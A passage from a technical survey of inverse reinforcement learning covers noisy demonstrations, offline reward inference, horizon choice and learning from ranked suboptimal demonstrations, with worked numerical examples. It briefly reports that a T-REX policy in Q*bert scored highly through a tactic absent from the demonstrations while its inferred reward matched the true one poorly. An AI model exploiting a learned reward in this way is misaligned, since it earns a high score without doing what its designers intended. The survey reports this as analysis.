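The obvious method, averaging the recorded states at each moment, can erase a manoeuvre because the pilot flies each attempt at a slightly different speed. Suppose one flight loops between heights of 10 and 20 metres and a second does the same half a loop later. Whenever one helicopter is at the top, the other is at the bottom, so the average height stays at 15 metres and the loop disappears.

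The average trajectory may also be physically impossible. Suppose the helicopter holds its height while banked 60° to the left in one flight and 60° to the right in another. At that angle only half the rotor's thrust points upwards, so the thrust must be twice the helicopter's weight. Averaging the two flights gives an upright helicopter at constant height with that same thrust, which would make a real helicopter accelerate upwards.

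### How the recordings arise from the hidden trajectory

Coates and colleagues write down a *generative model*, a description of how the hidden trajectory could have produced the recordings. Its two main equations are

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + βₜ + noise

yⱼ = z_τ(j) + δⱼ + noise

The first equation describes how the helicopter moves. In it, zₜ is the helicopter's intended state and control inputs at time t, and f is a crude model of its dynamics. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, report errors of up to 3g in the model's predictions of vertical acceleration during some manoeuvres. The term βₜ corrects the model at each point of the manoeuvre. It changes slowly and is the same for every flight.

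In the second equation, yⱼ is the j-th recorded moment of a flight and corresponds to moment τ(j) of the hidden trajectory. The hidden trajectory has twice as many steps as the average recording, and each recorded step advances it by one, two or three steps. A flight can therefore run at 0.5 to 1.5 times the typical speed.

The term δⱼ is the flight's *drift*. Pilots find it hard to keep a helicopter over one spot during aerobatics, and a helicopter that is two metres too far north will still be about two metres too far north a moment later. Coates and colleagues therefore give each flight its own slowly wandering position error, because noise that is independent from one moment to the next describes these errors badly.

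The model also uses advice of the kind an instructor might give a novice, such as that a good flip stays in one place or that a vertical loop lies in a single plane. It treats this advice as another noisy measurement of the hidden trajectory, and the assumed noise determines how closely the trajectory must follow it. The advice for flips has to allow some movement because no helicopter can flip perfectly on the spot.

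### Fitting the model

With the flights correctly aligned in time, estimating the hidden trajectory would be a standard problem. With the trajectory known, aligning the flights would be easy. Coates and colleagues know neither, so they alternate:

1. Keep the alignment fixed and run a *Kalman smoother*. For each moment, it combines the physics model's predictions with measurements from before and after, and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.
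2. Use the result to update the *covariances*, which describe the size of the errors in the physics, the recordings, the drift and the advice.
3. Keep the most likely trajectory fixed and realign each flight to it by *dynamic time warping*, a method from speech recognition that stretches and compresses one sequence to match another.
4. Return to step 1.

The first two steps are an example of *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between inferring hidden quantities and re-estimating the model's parameters. The third step is an approximation that is not guaranteed to improve the original objective, although it worked very well in Abbeel and colleagues' experiments.

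Coates and colleagues choose the covariances and the alignment by taking all possible hidden trajectories into account, and pick the most likely trajectory only at the end. If the algorithm instead chose the trajectory and the covariances that fit best together, a trajectory that followed the crude physics exactly, with the physics noise set to zero, would have an infinite likelihood even if it matched the recordings poorly.

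The alignment also improves the physics model. For each moment of the manoeuvre, Coates and colleagues fit a local model that gives most weight to flight data from within a second or two of that moment. This partly makes up for variables missing from the recorded state, such as the airflow around the helicopter.

### The flights

In the full procedure that Abbeel and colleagues describe, the pilot flies a manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers select the good attempts, typically about five. The controller's reward penalises distance from the inferred trajectory, departures from the inferred control inputs and sudden changes in the controls. The researchers chose this reward themselves, so the demonstrations determine the path to follow but not how much each kind of error matters.

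During rolls on the spot, the helicopter's position had a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the team's earlier controller, which followed a handwritten path. The improvement was even clearer for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. Handwritten paths for this manoeuvre failed repeatedly, but the inferred path worked on the first attempt.

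The helicopter also flew a complete airshow. Its root-mean-square distance from the inferred target path was 3.29 metres on the first flight and 1.75 metres after the team added data from the helicopter's own flights to the physics model. These figures measure how closely the helicopter followed that path, but they don't show that the pilot had intended it.

Coates and colleagues conclude that their controllers fly as well as the pilot and often better. They support this with plots of the autonomous and human flights but give no error figure for the pilot. Abbeel and colleagues add that the pilot agreed the controller flew better than he had. He is a good judge of what he was attempting, but one person's opinion is weaker evidence than the measured comparison with the earlier controller.

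### One noise term for two kinds of error

The noise in the recording equation includes both sensor errors and the pilot's mistakes. Combining them does no harm when the aim is to follow the intended trajectory. If a recorded position is a metre from the intended one, the helicopter should aim for the intended position whether the camera or the pilot caused the error. Abbeel and colleagues also found that a fairly wide range of rewards worked well, probably because the inferred path was close to one the helicopter could fly.

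Distinguishing the pilot's errors from sensor errors matters for estimating how much he cared about staying in position. Suppose his reward for being x metres off the intended path is −cx², and that he behaves as maximum entropy IRL assumes. His errors at any one moment then follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2c). If the recorded positions have a variance of 4 square metres and all of it comes from the pilot, c is 0.125. If the sensors account for 3 of the 4, the pilot's own variance is 1 and c is 0.5. The estimated path is the same in both cases, but in the second the pilot cares four times as much about staying on it.

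A separate test of the sensors can show how much of the spread in the recordings is sensor error. Abbeel and colleagues' ground cameras were accurate to about 25 cm at 40 metres, so camera error could explain little of a spread of several metres. The remaining spread could mean that the pilot didn't mind being two metres off, or that he minded a great deal but couldn't fly more accurately.

### Filling in hidden steps within IRL

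*Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (Bogert, Lin and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to maximum entropy IRL. The method starts with a guess at the reward. The E-step uses the current reward to calculate the probability of each possible way of filling in the hidden parts, then averages the feature counts over all of them, weighted by those probabilities. The M-step runs ordinary maximum entropy IRL on these averages to get a new reward. The two steps repeat until the reward stops changing.

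Suppose the commuter's phone records 60 complete trips, 48 by the river and 12 by the main road, and loses its signal at the fork on another 40. If we start by guessing that both roads are equally likely, the E-step assigns 20 of the 40 incomplete trips to the river, for an overall river share of 68%. The M-step then finds the reward that predicts this share. With that reward, the next E-step assigns 27 of the incomplete trips to the river, and the share rises to 75%. As the steps repeat, the share converges to 80%, the same as in the complete trips.

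The 80% estimate is correct if the signal fails equally often on both roads. If the phone loses its signal only on the main road, all 40 incomplete trips went that way and the river road's true share is 48%. EM would still settle at 80% unless the analyst includes in the model where the gaps occur. To improve on an estimate from the complete trips alone, EM needs evidence about the hidden part of each incomplete trip, such as the time between the last position before the gap and the first one after it.

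Bogert and colleagues tested the EM method in a simulation where a drone watches a fugitive cross a grid partly covered by forest. They measured how much value the learned policy lost under the fugitive's true reward. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL, which ignored the hidden steps, still had a substantial loss after 50 trajectories. EM reduced the loss to zero, as did an older method designed for hidden regions. When the hidden region changed between trajectories, EM was the only one of the three that could be used.

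In a second test, a robot arm learned to sort 24 balls from one recording of a person doing it. Half the balls were soft clay and needed a gentle grip, but the cameras could not measure grip force. The recording did show how long each action took, and people take longer to grip gently. The last row of the table is a control in which the researchers told the learner which grip the person used.

| Method | Correctly sorted | Dropped | Damaged |
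|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL, ignoring grip | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Older method for hidden regions | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Control with the grip known | 23 | 1 | 0 |

EM matched the control's performance but not its reward. The control weighted gentle handling of the two kinds of clay ball almost equally, at 0.50 each, while EM gave them 0.37 and 0.01. Both rewards made the arm grip all the clay balls gently in this task, but if gentle handling had greater drawbacks, the arm would stop being gentle with the kind weighted 0.01 much sooner under EM's reward than under the control's.

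### Noisy observations

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) extends EM to cases where the learner never observes the expert's states and actions directly. It adds an *observation model*, which gives the probability of each sensor reading given the expert's state and action. The E-step weights each possible trajectory by how well it explains the readings and by how likely the expert is to follow it under the current reward. There are usually too many trajectories to list, so the method samples them.

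The same calculation can correct the mismatched GPS trips on routes A and B. The log labels 58% of trips as A, but the software is known to mislabel 30% of B trips as A. If the analyst first guesses that A's share is 50%, a trip labelled A has a 77% chance of having taken A. This lowers A's estimated share to 45%, and further rounds give 42%, 41% and finally the true 40%. An analyst who picked the most likely route for each trip would accept every label and stay at 58%.

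Shahryari and Doshi's robot had to learn another robot's patrol route, largely from the sound of its movement, and then reach a goal without being seen. Loudness indicates the patroller's distance, but a single reading cannot show whether it is approaching or leaving, so the researchers fitted a curve to the loudness over each time step. In ten physical trials per method, the robot succeeded seven times with EM, four times using only the most likely state and action at each moment, and once when it set off at a random time. If the first two methods were equally good, EM would still lead by three or more successes almost one time in five. The simulations are stronger evidence for EM, because its advantage grew as the researchers added noise.

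### Summing over the possibilities directly

EM can be slow and may settle on a local optimum. Bogert and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points in the drone simulation to reduce the second risk. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, replace EM's alternating steps with gradient ascent on the reward. They calculate the probability of the visible data under a given reward by summing over the hidden steps and possible sensor errors, then combine it with a prior. They report large gains over EM in accuracy and speed on a small grid problem. A robot using their method also learned to sort blemished onions from good ones by watching a person. The method requires the analyst to know the sensor's error rates and which parts of the trajectory are hidden.

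Mai and colleagues handle GPS gaps with linear equations that also sum over the hidden steps directly. Suppose a driver leaves A for B with probability 0.7 and for C with probability 0.3. Half the drivers at B and all the drivers at C continue to D. The probability of reaching D is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. One such equation for every road link accounts for paths of every length, so there is no need to list them.

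One system of linear equations can cover all the gaps in trips with the same destination, so the number of systems to solve does not grow with the number of gaps. Solving linear equations also makes training on complete trips faster. For the taxi data, one calculation of the likelihood and its gradient took 1.5 seconds, compared with 96 seconds for the usual iterative method, and the two methods learned almost the same reward.

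### Newer repairs

Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, correct the averages in the log for noise before inferring the expert's costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Suppose a driver's average squared distance from the centre of the lane is 0.04 square metres, and the GPS adds independent noise with a variance of 4 square metres. The average in the log will be 4.04, which wrongly suggests that the driver hardly cares about staying centred. Subtracting the known noise variance recovers 0.04. They combine this kind of correction with a model of the system's motion, and prove that their estimate approaches the true costs as the data grow, provided that the costs are a weighted sum of known features and the expert is optimal.

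They also assume that the noise is independent of the expert's actions and that its exact distribution is known from calibration. In the lane example, a 1% error in the assumed noise variance would be as large as the 0.04 the analyst wants to measure. The assumption of an optimal expert is just as important. Coates and colleagues' noise term can account for the pilot's mistakes, but Wang and colleagues model only sensor noise, so their method treats any mistake by the expert as a preference.

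Other recent methods learn the pattern of good behaviour from the demonstrations themselves. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) first separates clean samples from noisy ones, then trains a diffusion model (a neural network that learns to remove noise) on the clean samples and uses it to restore the noisy ones. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* instead adjusts the demonstrated actions towards a policy that explains their overall trend simply and clearly. For example, if a person teaching a robot air hockey usually aims at the puck but sometimes misses, the misses should influence the policy less than the trend does.

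For robots that can practise, *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) turns a flawed reference motion into a feasible one by imitating it repeatedly. It argues that correcting recordings offline often requires an accurate physics model and cannot produce a motion more agile than the original. Coates and colleagues managed with a crude model because they could correct it from the demonstrations, and they too improved the result with data from later flights.

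### When every recording contains the same mistake

Methods that combine several recordings rely on the errors differing from one recording to the next. Suppose the pilot means to finish a flip at a height of 20 metres but always loses about 3 metres, and five flights end at 17.5, 16.2, 17.9, 16.8 and 16.6 metres. The average is 17.0 metres with a standard error of 0.3, so the method would estimate with some confidence that the pilot intended to finish at 17 metres.

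The drift term does not correct a mistake that every demonstration shares. Each flight has its own drift, which is as likely to go up as down, so under this model five separate downward drifts of 3 metres are a less likely explanation of the recordings than an intended height of 17 metres. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* would have the same difficulty, because it would treat the shared mistake as part of the trend. Filtering also fails if all the samples that look clean contain the mistake.

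Advice can correct the estimate, but only if the analyst trusts it enough. Suppose the pilot says that the flip should end at 20 metres, and the analyst treats this as a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the analyst ignores drift and physics and weights each source by the inverse of its variance, the estimate rises only from 17.0 to 17.3 metres. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres for the advice, it rises to 19.7 metres. Allowing for drift makes the recorded heights less reliable, so the advice has more influence.

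Even when errors differ between recordings, correcting them with the wrong noise model can be worse than not correcting them at all. In the example of routes A and B, the software's only error is to record some B trips as A. If the analyst assumes instead that 15% of trips on each route are recorded as the other, the corrected share of A is (0.58 − 0.15)/0.70, or 61%, which is further from the true 40% than the uncorrected 58%.

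## Inferring a reward from a fixed log, without new trials

Even a log with no recording errors contains only the actions that someone took. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs a simulator or a model of the environment to measure which states each newly computed policy visits. A hospital cannot let an algorithm try out treatments to see how patients respond. An *offline* method, which learns without new trials, therefore has to model the consequences of untried actions or treat them as unknown.

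A guess about an untried action can change the inferred reward. Suppose the commuter who always takes the river road could also use a hill road that never appears in the log. The river road scores 5w − 24, and each minute on the hill road scores −1. If the analyst's model puts the hill road at 30 minutes, the minimum for w, the value of the riverside, stays at 0.8. If the model puts it at 12 minutes, the driver has passed up a much quicker route, and the minimum rises to 2.4. An error in the estimated time for the hill road can therefore triple the minimum value inferred for the riverside.

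Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because it does not need to predict where an action leads. It is often the better choice for imitation under unchanged conditions. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) compared cloning with its own IRL method on three simulated control tasks, and cloning did as well or better in 13 of 15 comparisons. Offline IRL is worth the extra work only for someone who needs the reward itself.

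### Modelling the environment and penalising its gaps

In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), Zeng, Li and colleagues use a learned model to fill gaps in the log. Their method takes expert trajectories and a separate set of transitions from any source, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It first trains several models to predict the next state. Where the models disagree, usually because the data are sparse, it attaches a penalty U(s, a) to the action.

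The second stage is maximum-likelihood IRL inside the learned model. It looks for the reward r that maximises the average over expert trajectories of

Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the policy that maximises r plus the (negative) penalty U plus an entropy bonus in the learned model. Solving for π afresh after every change in the reward would be slow, so the algorithm alternates between one improvement to the policy and one update to the reward.

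In the commuter's case, a penalty of 10 lowers the hill road's score from −12 to −22, which is worse than the main road's −20, so the minimum w returns to 0.8. This is a good correction if the 12 minutes was a modelling error. But if the hill road does take 12 minutes and the driver avoids it because they dislike hills, the penalty already accounts for the avoidance, and the method will probably not learn the dislike. A planner that later reused the reward without the penalty would then send the driver over the hill.

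Zeng and colleagues prove that the transition data need to cover only the state-action pairs that the expert visits, which greatly reduces the data required. They guarantee that the inferred reward explains the expert's actions almost as well as any other reward could, given the learned model and its penalties, but not that it is close to the true reward. The guarantee would hold even if the model were badly wrong about the hill road.

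In tests on simulated robots, the method outperformed earlier offline IRL and imitation methods, especially with few demonstrations.

### Reading the reward off the values

Other methods do without a transition model. They estimate Q(s, a), the expected total from taking action a in state s and behaving as the expert would afterwards, and then subtract the part that comes later:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average of V(s′)

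Here s′ is the next state, and V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a) is the value of state s to an expert who follows the maximum causal entropy model. For recorded actions, the log contains examples of s′.

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, alternates between estimating Q for the current reward and using this formula to update the reward. The input is a log of transitions, some of them by an expert, and the output is a reward and a matching Q. The danger is that the estimated Q may be far too high for actions missing from the log. Park therefore adds a penalty for each logged action a:

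ln Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The sum runs over all actions a′, so the penalty is large when some unlogged action has a higher Q-value than the logged one. It equals the negative log probability of the logged action under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so it fits the estimates to the observed behaviour as well as making them cautious. Without the penalty, the method would learn nothing about the expert, because a Q that satisfied the formula exactly would give back the starting reward. Park applies the penalty to the whole log, so if some of the people in it were unskilled, the reward will favour their actions too.

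With a single expert trajectory, policies trained on Park's reward beat cloning and two other imitation methods on three of four simulated robots. Park trained the final policies by trial and error in the simulator, so only the reward inference was offline. Park did not compare the method with that of Zeng and colleagues.

Jarrett and colleagues' energy-based distribution matching, from 2020, needs even less data, since its only input is the expert's state-action pairs. One network provides both a policy and a model of which states the expert visits, and it is trained to make the recorded actions and states likely. The method outputs a policy but no separate reward. Jarrett and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier offline imitation methods on control and healthcare data. But the method uses no transitions, so training does not constrain the modelled states to match those the policy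 would reach.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids alternating between reward and policy updates. The method uses the spread of the expert's actions. Suppose a driver's speeds on one road follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km/h and a standard deviation of 5 km/h. At 55 km/h, the log of the probability density falls at a rate of 0.2 per km/h. If the driver follows the maximum causal entropy model, Q falls at the same rate. A diffusion model trained on the demonstrations estimates these slopes for every state, and a second network learns a Q function with those slopes.

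The slopes show how actions compare within a state but not how good the state is, so all of a state's Q-values could be higher or lower by the same amount. The second stage chooses this offset for each state so that the implied rewards stay small and states that end the task have a value of zero. The third stage calculates the reward from the resulting Q-values. Each stage runs once, using the expert's demonstrations and a second log from a simple reference policy.

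Including the time to train the diffusion model, the method took 41% to 69% less time than its fastest competitor on six simulated tasks. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 for the next best offline method and 0.47 for Zeng and colleagues' method. Correlation with the true reward is a stricter test than imitation, but it can be low even when two rewards rank every policy identically, because the offsets in the second stage are a form of potential shaping.

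### The economists' anchor

Economists who fit dynamic discrete choice models have worked on the same problem for decades, usually with fixed logs. Their standard models make the same predictions as maximum causal entropy, so they face the same ambiguity from potential shaping. They usually address it with an *anchor action*, which is available in every state and whose reward there the analyst already knows.

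The standard example comes from the economist John Rust, who in 1987 studied how the manager of a bus company decided when to replace engines. Replacement is the anchor because an analyst can look up the price of an engine. In Kang and colleagues' simulated version, replacement costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. Continuing costs 1 per unit of mileage and adds one, two, three or four units with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.95.

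The observed choices and the anchor together determine every other reward. In this model, the log probability of an action equals Q(s, a) − V(s). With a new engine, at mileage 1, the simulated manager chooses replacement 9.27% of the time, and −ln 0.0927 = 2.38. So

V(1) = −5 + 0.95 × V(1) + 2.38

which gives V(1) = −52.4. Replacement always leads back to mileage 1, so its Q is −5 − 0.95 × 52.4 = −54.8 at every mileage. Adding −ln of the replacement probability at any other mileage gives the value there. At mileage 1, continuing has a Q of −52.5 and leads to states with an average value of −54.2. Its reward is therefore −52.5 + 0.95 × 54.2, or about −1, which is the true cost.

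Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any value for it is compatible with any observed behaviour. The value still matters when conditions change. Suppose replacing a worn engine costs more than replacing a newer one, but the analyst assumes 5 for both. The inferred costs of continuing will shift to compensate, so the model will still reproduce the manager's choices perfectly. But that shift depends on how fast the present buses accumulate mileage, so predictions for buses used differently could be wrong.

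The calculation above used the exact transition probabilities. In a large problem the analyst has to estimate the average V(s′) from the log, and this estimate can introduce a bias because the analyst can't repeat an action. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and γ = 0.9. Even if Q is exactly right, comparing it with single outcomes leaves an average squared error of 0.9² × 25 = 20.25. A method that minimises this error can reduce it by assigning the two next states values that are too close together, and more logged data will not correct this. A learner that could run new trials could take the same action twice from the same state and use the two outcomes to remove the bias.

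Kang and colleagues' method, GLADIUS, instead trains a second network to predict the average next value and subtracts the spread around it. Its objective combines the likelihood of the observed choices with the error in the value equation at the anchor action. The likelihood alone is not enough to recover the rewards accurately. With 50 simulated buses, rewards derived from a cloned policy were wrong by 81% on average, compared with 3.4% for GLADIUS.

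### Mileages that the log hardly reaches

Kang and colleagues recorded each of the 50 buses for 100 periods. They compared GLADIUS with Rust's algorithm, which repeatedly solves the manager's decision problem with different costs until the predicted choices fit the log. Unlike GLADIUS, Rust's algorithm was given the exact transition probabilities and told that the cost of continuing is proportional to mileage. The table gives the estimated reward for continuing. Its counts come from 1,000 decisions, apparently the fifth of the data held back for testing.

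| Mileage | Decisions to continue | True reward | Rust's algorithm | GLADIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | −1.00 | −0.97 | −1.07 |
| 4 | 24 | −4.00 | −3.86 | −3.84 |
| 5 | 8 | −5.00 | −4.83 | −4.88 |
| 6 | 4 | −6.00 | −5.79 | −6.64 |
| 7 | 1 | −7.00 | −6.76 | −8.41 |
| 8 | 0 | −8.00 | −7.72 | −10.17 |
| 10 | 0 | −10.00 | −9.65 | −13.68 |

Up to mileage 5, the two methods are about equally accurate. At mileage 10, Rust's algorithm is off by only 3.5%, while GLADIUS is off by 37%. Rust's algorithm uses decisions at every mileage to estimate a single number for the cost of continuing, the cost per unit of mileage, so the many decisions at mileage 1 also improve its estimate at mileage 10. GLADIUS uses a flexible neural network, which isn't constrained to continue the trend from low mileages. Above mileage 5, its estimates fall by about 1.76 per unit instead of 1. With 1,000 buses, they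 fall by about 0.86 per unit there, and the error at mileage 10 shrinks to 6% in the other direction.

The overall error rates, 3.6% for Rust's algorithm and 3.4% for GLADIUS, do not show this difference because each mileage counts in proportion to how often it occurs. GLADIUS also takes the replacement cost as given, so it makes almost no error on the 443 decisions to replace. For decisions to continue, the average error works out to 6.2% for GLADIUS and 3.5% for Rust's algorithm.

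The correct formula extrapolates well because it supplies information that the log lacks, but an incorrect formula would supply false information in the same way. Suppose engines became far more expensive to run from mileage 8 onwards. The manager already replaces more than 99% of the engines that reach mileage 8, so the log would hardly change. Rust's algorithm would still estimate a cost of about 8 there, and no one could detect the error from the data.

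### Leaving the untried actions open

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) avoid guessing about untried actions by making the feasible reward set reflect the uncertainty about them. A log that covers only some states is not enough to establish whether the expert's policy is optimal in every state, so they require only that it earns the highest possible total reward from the usual starting states.

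Even checking this requires comparing the expert's actions with the alternatives, and an infinitely long log would still not show the outcomes of actions that nobody tried. They therefore define two sets that a log can determine. The inner set contains the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour whatever the untried actions would have led to, and the outer set contains those that fit for at least one possible set of outcomes.

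Suppose the analyst knows from the hill road's length that driving it takes between 10 and 60 minutes. If it takes 10, w must be at least 2.8, which gives the inner set. If it takes 20 or more, w only has to be at least 0.8, which gives the outer set. A w of 3 certainly fits the driver's choices, a w of 1 may fit, and a w of 0.5 cannot. The earlier model's estimate of 12 minutes amounted to picking one point between these limits.

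A finite log adds sampling error. Lazzati and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm, PIRLO, allows for this error in both sets. With high probability, its inner set contains only rewards that truly fit, and its outer set contains every reward that does. However, it needs more data than their simpler algorithm.

The method of Zeng and colleagues penalizes the hill road, which is prudent for a planner who might otherwise send someone along it. Here the analyst wants to be sure that a reward explains the driver's choice, so caution means allowing for the possibility that the hill road is excellent and the driver still turned it down.

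The inner set always contains the reward that gives 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, which only restates the behaviour. To narrow the gap between the two sets, an analyst needs records of people taking other actions. Lazzati and colleagues therefore assume a second log, from a policy that takes the expert's actions at least some of the time and may also take others. They prove a negative result for logs that come only from an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. The people in the second log need not be skilled, because a poor driver's trip over the hill still shows how long that road takes.

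### Looking less far ahead

A log may cover all the relevant actions and still contain few demonstrations. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that in this case a discount factor smaller than the expert's own, which shortens the horizon, often gives better results. With a long horizon, a reward anywhere later in the trip could explain a driver's turn, so many more rewards could explain a handful of trips than with a short one.

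Let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the method looks, and let h₀ be the same quantity for the expert. Rewritten in these terms, Xu and colleagues' bound on the value that the learned policy loses is

loss ≤ R_max × [2h²√(L/2N) + (h₀ − h)]

R_max is the largest possible reward, and N is the number of recorded state-action pairs. L is a logarithm that grows with the number of states and the number of policies the method could produce. The first term is the error from inferring the reward from limited data, and it grows quickly with the horizon. The second term is the error from planning less far ahead than the expert, and it is zero when h = h₀.

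Suppose h₀ = 10 and L stays fixed at 10. With 2,000 recorded pairs, the bound at the full horizon is 10 × R_max, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than that. The bound is lowest at a horizon of 5 steps, where it is 7.5 × R_max. With 8,000 pairs, the full horizon gives the lowest bound. These bounds are too loose to predict actual losses, but they show why the best horizon gets longer with more data.

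In practice, Xu and colleagues choose the horizon by cross-validation, testing each candidate on demonstrations left out of training. Their experiments on four tasks support the analysis, which assumes known transition probabilities and an optimal expert.

The benefit is better policy performance, but the inferred reward may describe the expert's preferences less accurately. Suppose a driver takes a slow side street to reach a motorway ten steps later. A method that looks only three steps ahead cannot account for the motorway, so it assigns a high reward to the side street itself. If the motorway closed, a planner using that reward would still send the driver down the side street.

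## Using demonstrations of unequal or unknown quality

Combining several helicopter flights worked because one skilled pilot had attempted the same manoeuvre each time. Hospital, classroom and taxi logs mix people of very different skill and seldom identify the skilled ones. Analysts therefore tend to choose their experts by outcome, as Islam did using students' test scores and Castro and colleagues did using the share of time taxi drivers spent without a passenger. But bad decisions often turn out well, and analysts who select by outcome then count them as expert choices.

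### What selection by outcome lets in

Suppose a good decision succeeds 80% of the time and a bad one 60%, and both are equally common. Out of 200 cases, the good decision produces 80 successes and the bad one 60. An analyst who keeps only the successes has 140 demonstrations, and 43% of them contain the bad decision.

The good decision is still in the majority here, but if people made it in only 40% of cases, the successes would contain 64 good decisions and 72 bad ones. Maximum entropy IRL estimates preferences from frequencies, so it would then infer that experts prefer the bad decision.

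The analyst could have corrected the mistake by using the discarded failures. In this second example, the bad decision appears in 53% of the successes but 75% of the failures, so it is clearly associated with failure. However, the comparison is fair only if the cases were equally difficult, which they are not when doctors reserve a treatment for their sickest patients.

To learn more from a mixed log, an analyst has to add information about quality, such as a ranking of the trajectories, an estimate of each person's reliability, or an upper bound on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance.

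### Learning from rankings

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduce a method called trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, or T-REX. The analyst supplies trajectories in order from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and training adjusts the network until the better trajectories have higher totals. If J(τ) is the total inferred reward of trajectory τ, the model's probability that τⱼ is better than τᵢ is

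P(τⱼ better than τᵢ) = exp(J(τⱼ)) / (exp(J(τᵢ)) + exp(J(τⱼ)))

Training minimises the sum of −ln P over all the ranked pairs. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour in ordinary IRL, gives every pair a probability of one half, so it has a higher loss than any reward that tends to order the pairs correctly.

A ranking also solves the frequency problem. Suppose the analyst ranks every success above every failure. Among pairs with different decisions, the success contains the good decision 73% of the time, so the inferred reward gap is 0.98 in favour of the good decision. This gap is the same whether good decisions are common or rare, because the analyst is comparing successes with failures instead of counting choices.

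The policy can also outperform every demonstration. Suppose a robot walks 10, 20 and 30 metres in three recordings of equal length, and the analyst ranks the longer walks higher. A reward for moving forwards explains this ranking, and reinforcement learning can look for a policy that walks farther than 30 metres. A learner that matched the average of the three recordings would aim for 20 metres.

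T-REX needs only a few demonstrations because it trains on short pieces of them. For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used 5,000 random pairs of 50-step pieces and gave each piece the rank of the trajectory it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor trajectory can contain a good stretch. For most of the Atari games, they also chose pairs so that the piece from the better trajectory never started earlier than the piece from the worse one. This encourages a reward that rises over time, which is reasonable for games but might not be for hospital stays.

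The 12 demonstrations for each game came from partly trained game-playing programs and were ranked by true score. The screen images given to T-REX had the score hidden. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four of them. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. These results come from the best of three training runs for each game, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

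### When extrapolation fails

A ranking shows which direction is better within the range of the demonstrations. Suppose patients who received 0.5, 1 and 1.5 litres of fluid did progressively better. A reward that rises with the amount of fluid fits the ranking, but it would also score 5 litres above 1.5, and 5 litres could be dangerous.

Brown and colleagues found several such failures. In the game Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored zero. In Pong, the inferred reward was higher for long games that neither side won clearly, although the policy still did slightly better than the demonstrations. T-REX also did worse than the best demonstration on a simulated four-legged robot when it used the larger of two sets of demonstrations.

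A high score does not prove that the inferred reward was right either. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800, but the inferred reward corresponded poorly to the true one. The policy had found that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

Real rankings also contain mistakes. On one robot task, T-REX still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. When online workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, they ranked between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The outcome ranking in the example above gets 27% of the informative pairs wrong, which is within the workers' range of error. Random errors like these weaken the inferred preference, but if the workers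 had consistently preferred a flashy but poor style of play, the reward would have favoured that style.

Brown, Goo and Niekum's *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) removes the need for a human ranking. The method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's policy and adds increasing amounts of random noise to its actions. It assumes that more noise means worse performance, ranks the resulting trajectories by noise level and runs T-REX on them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this assumption may not hold in complex tasks. The assumption also fails when the demonstrator has a consistent fault. If a driver always misses the hidden sign for the river road, which is the better route, random turns will sometimes put the cloned driver on it, and D-REX will rank those trips lower.

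Some older methods use failed demonstrations without ranking them further. Brown and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson that looks for a policy whose average features match those of the successful demonstrations but not those of the failed ones. Grollman and Billard's 2011 method learns from failures alone, but a person has to sort them into attempts that overshot the goal and attempts that fell short. Knowing the direction of the error makes the failures useful because the correct movement must lie somewhere between the two groups.

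### Estimating how reliable each person is

If nobody can rank the trajectories, an analyst can try to estimate each demonstrator's skill from the log. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues proposed this for imitation learning in 2022, and Beliaev and Pedarsani's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends it to reward inference. The basic idea is that all the demonstrators share one reward but follow it with different amounts of noise.

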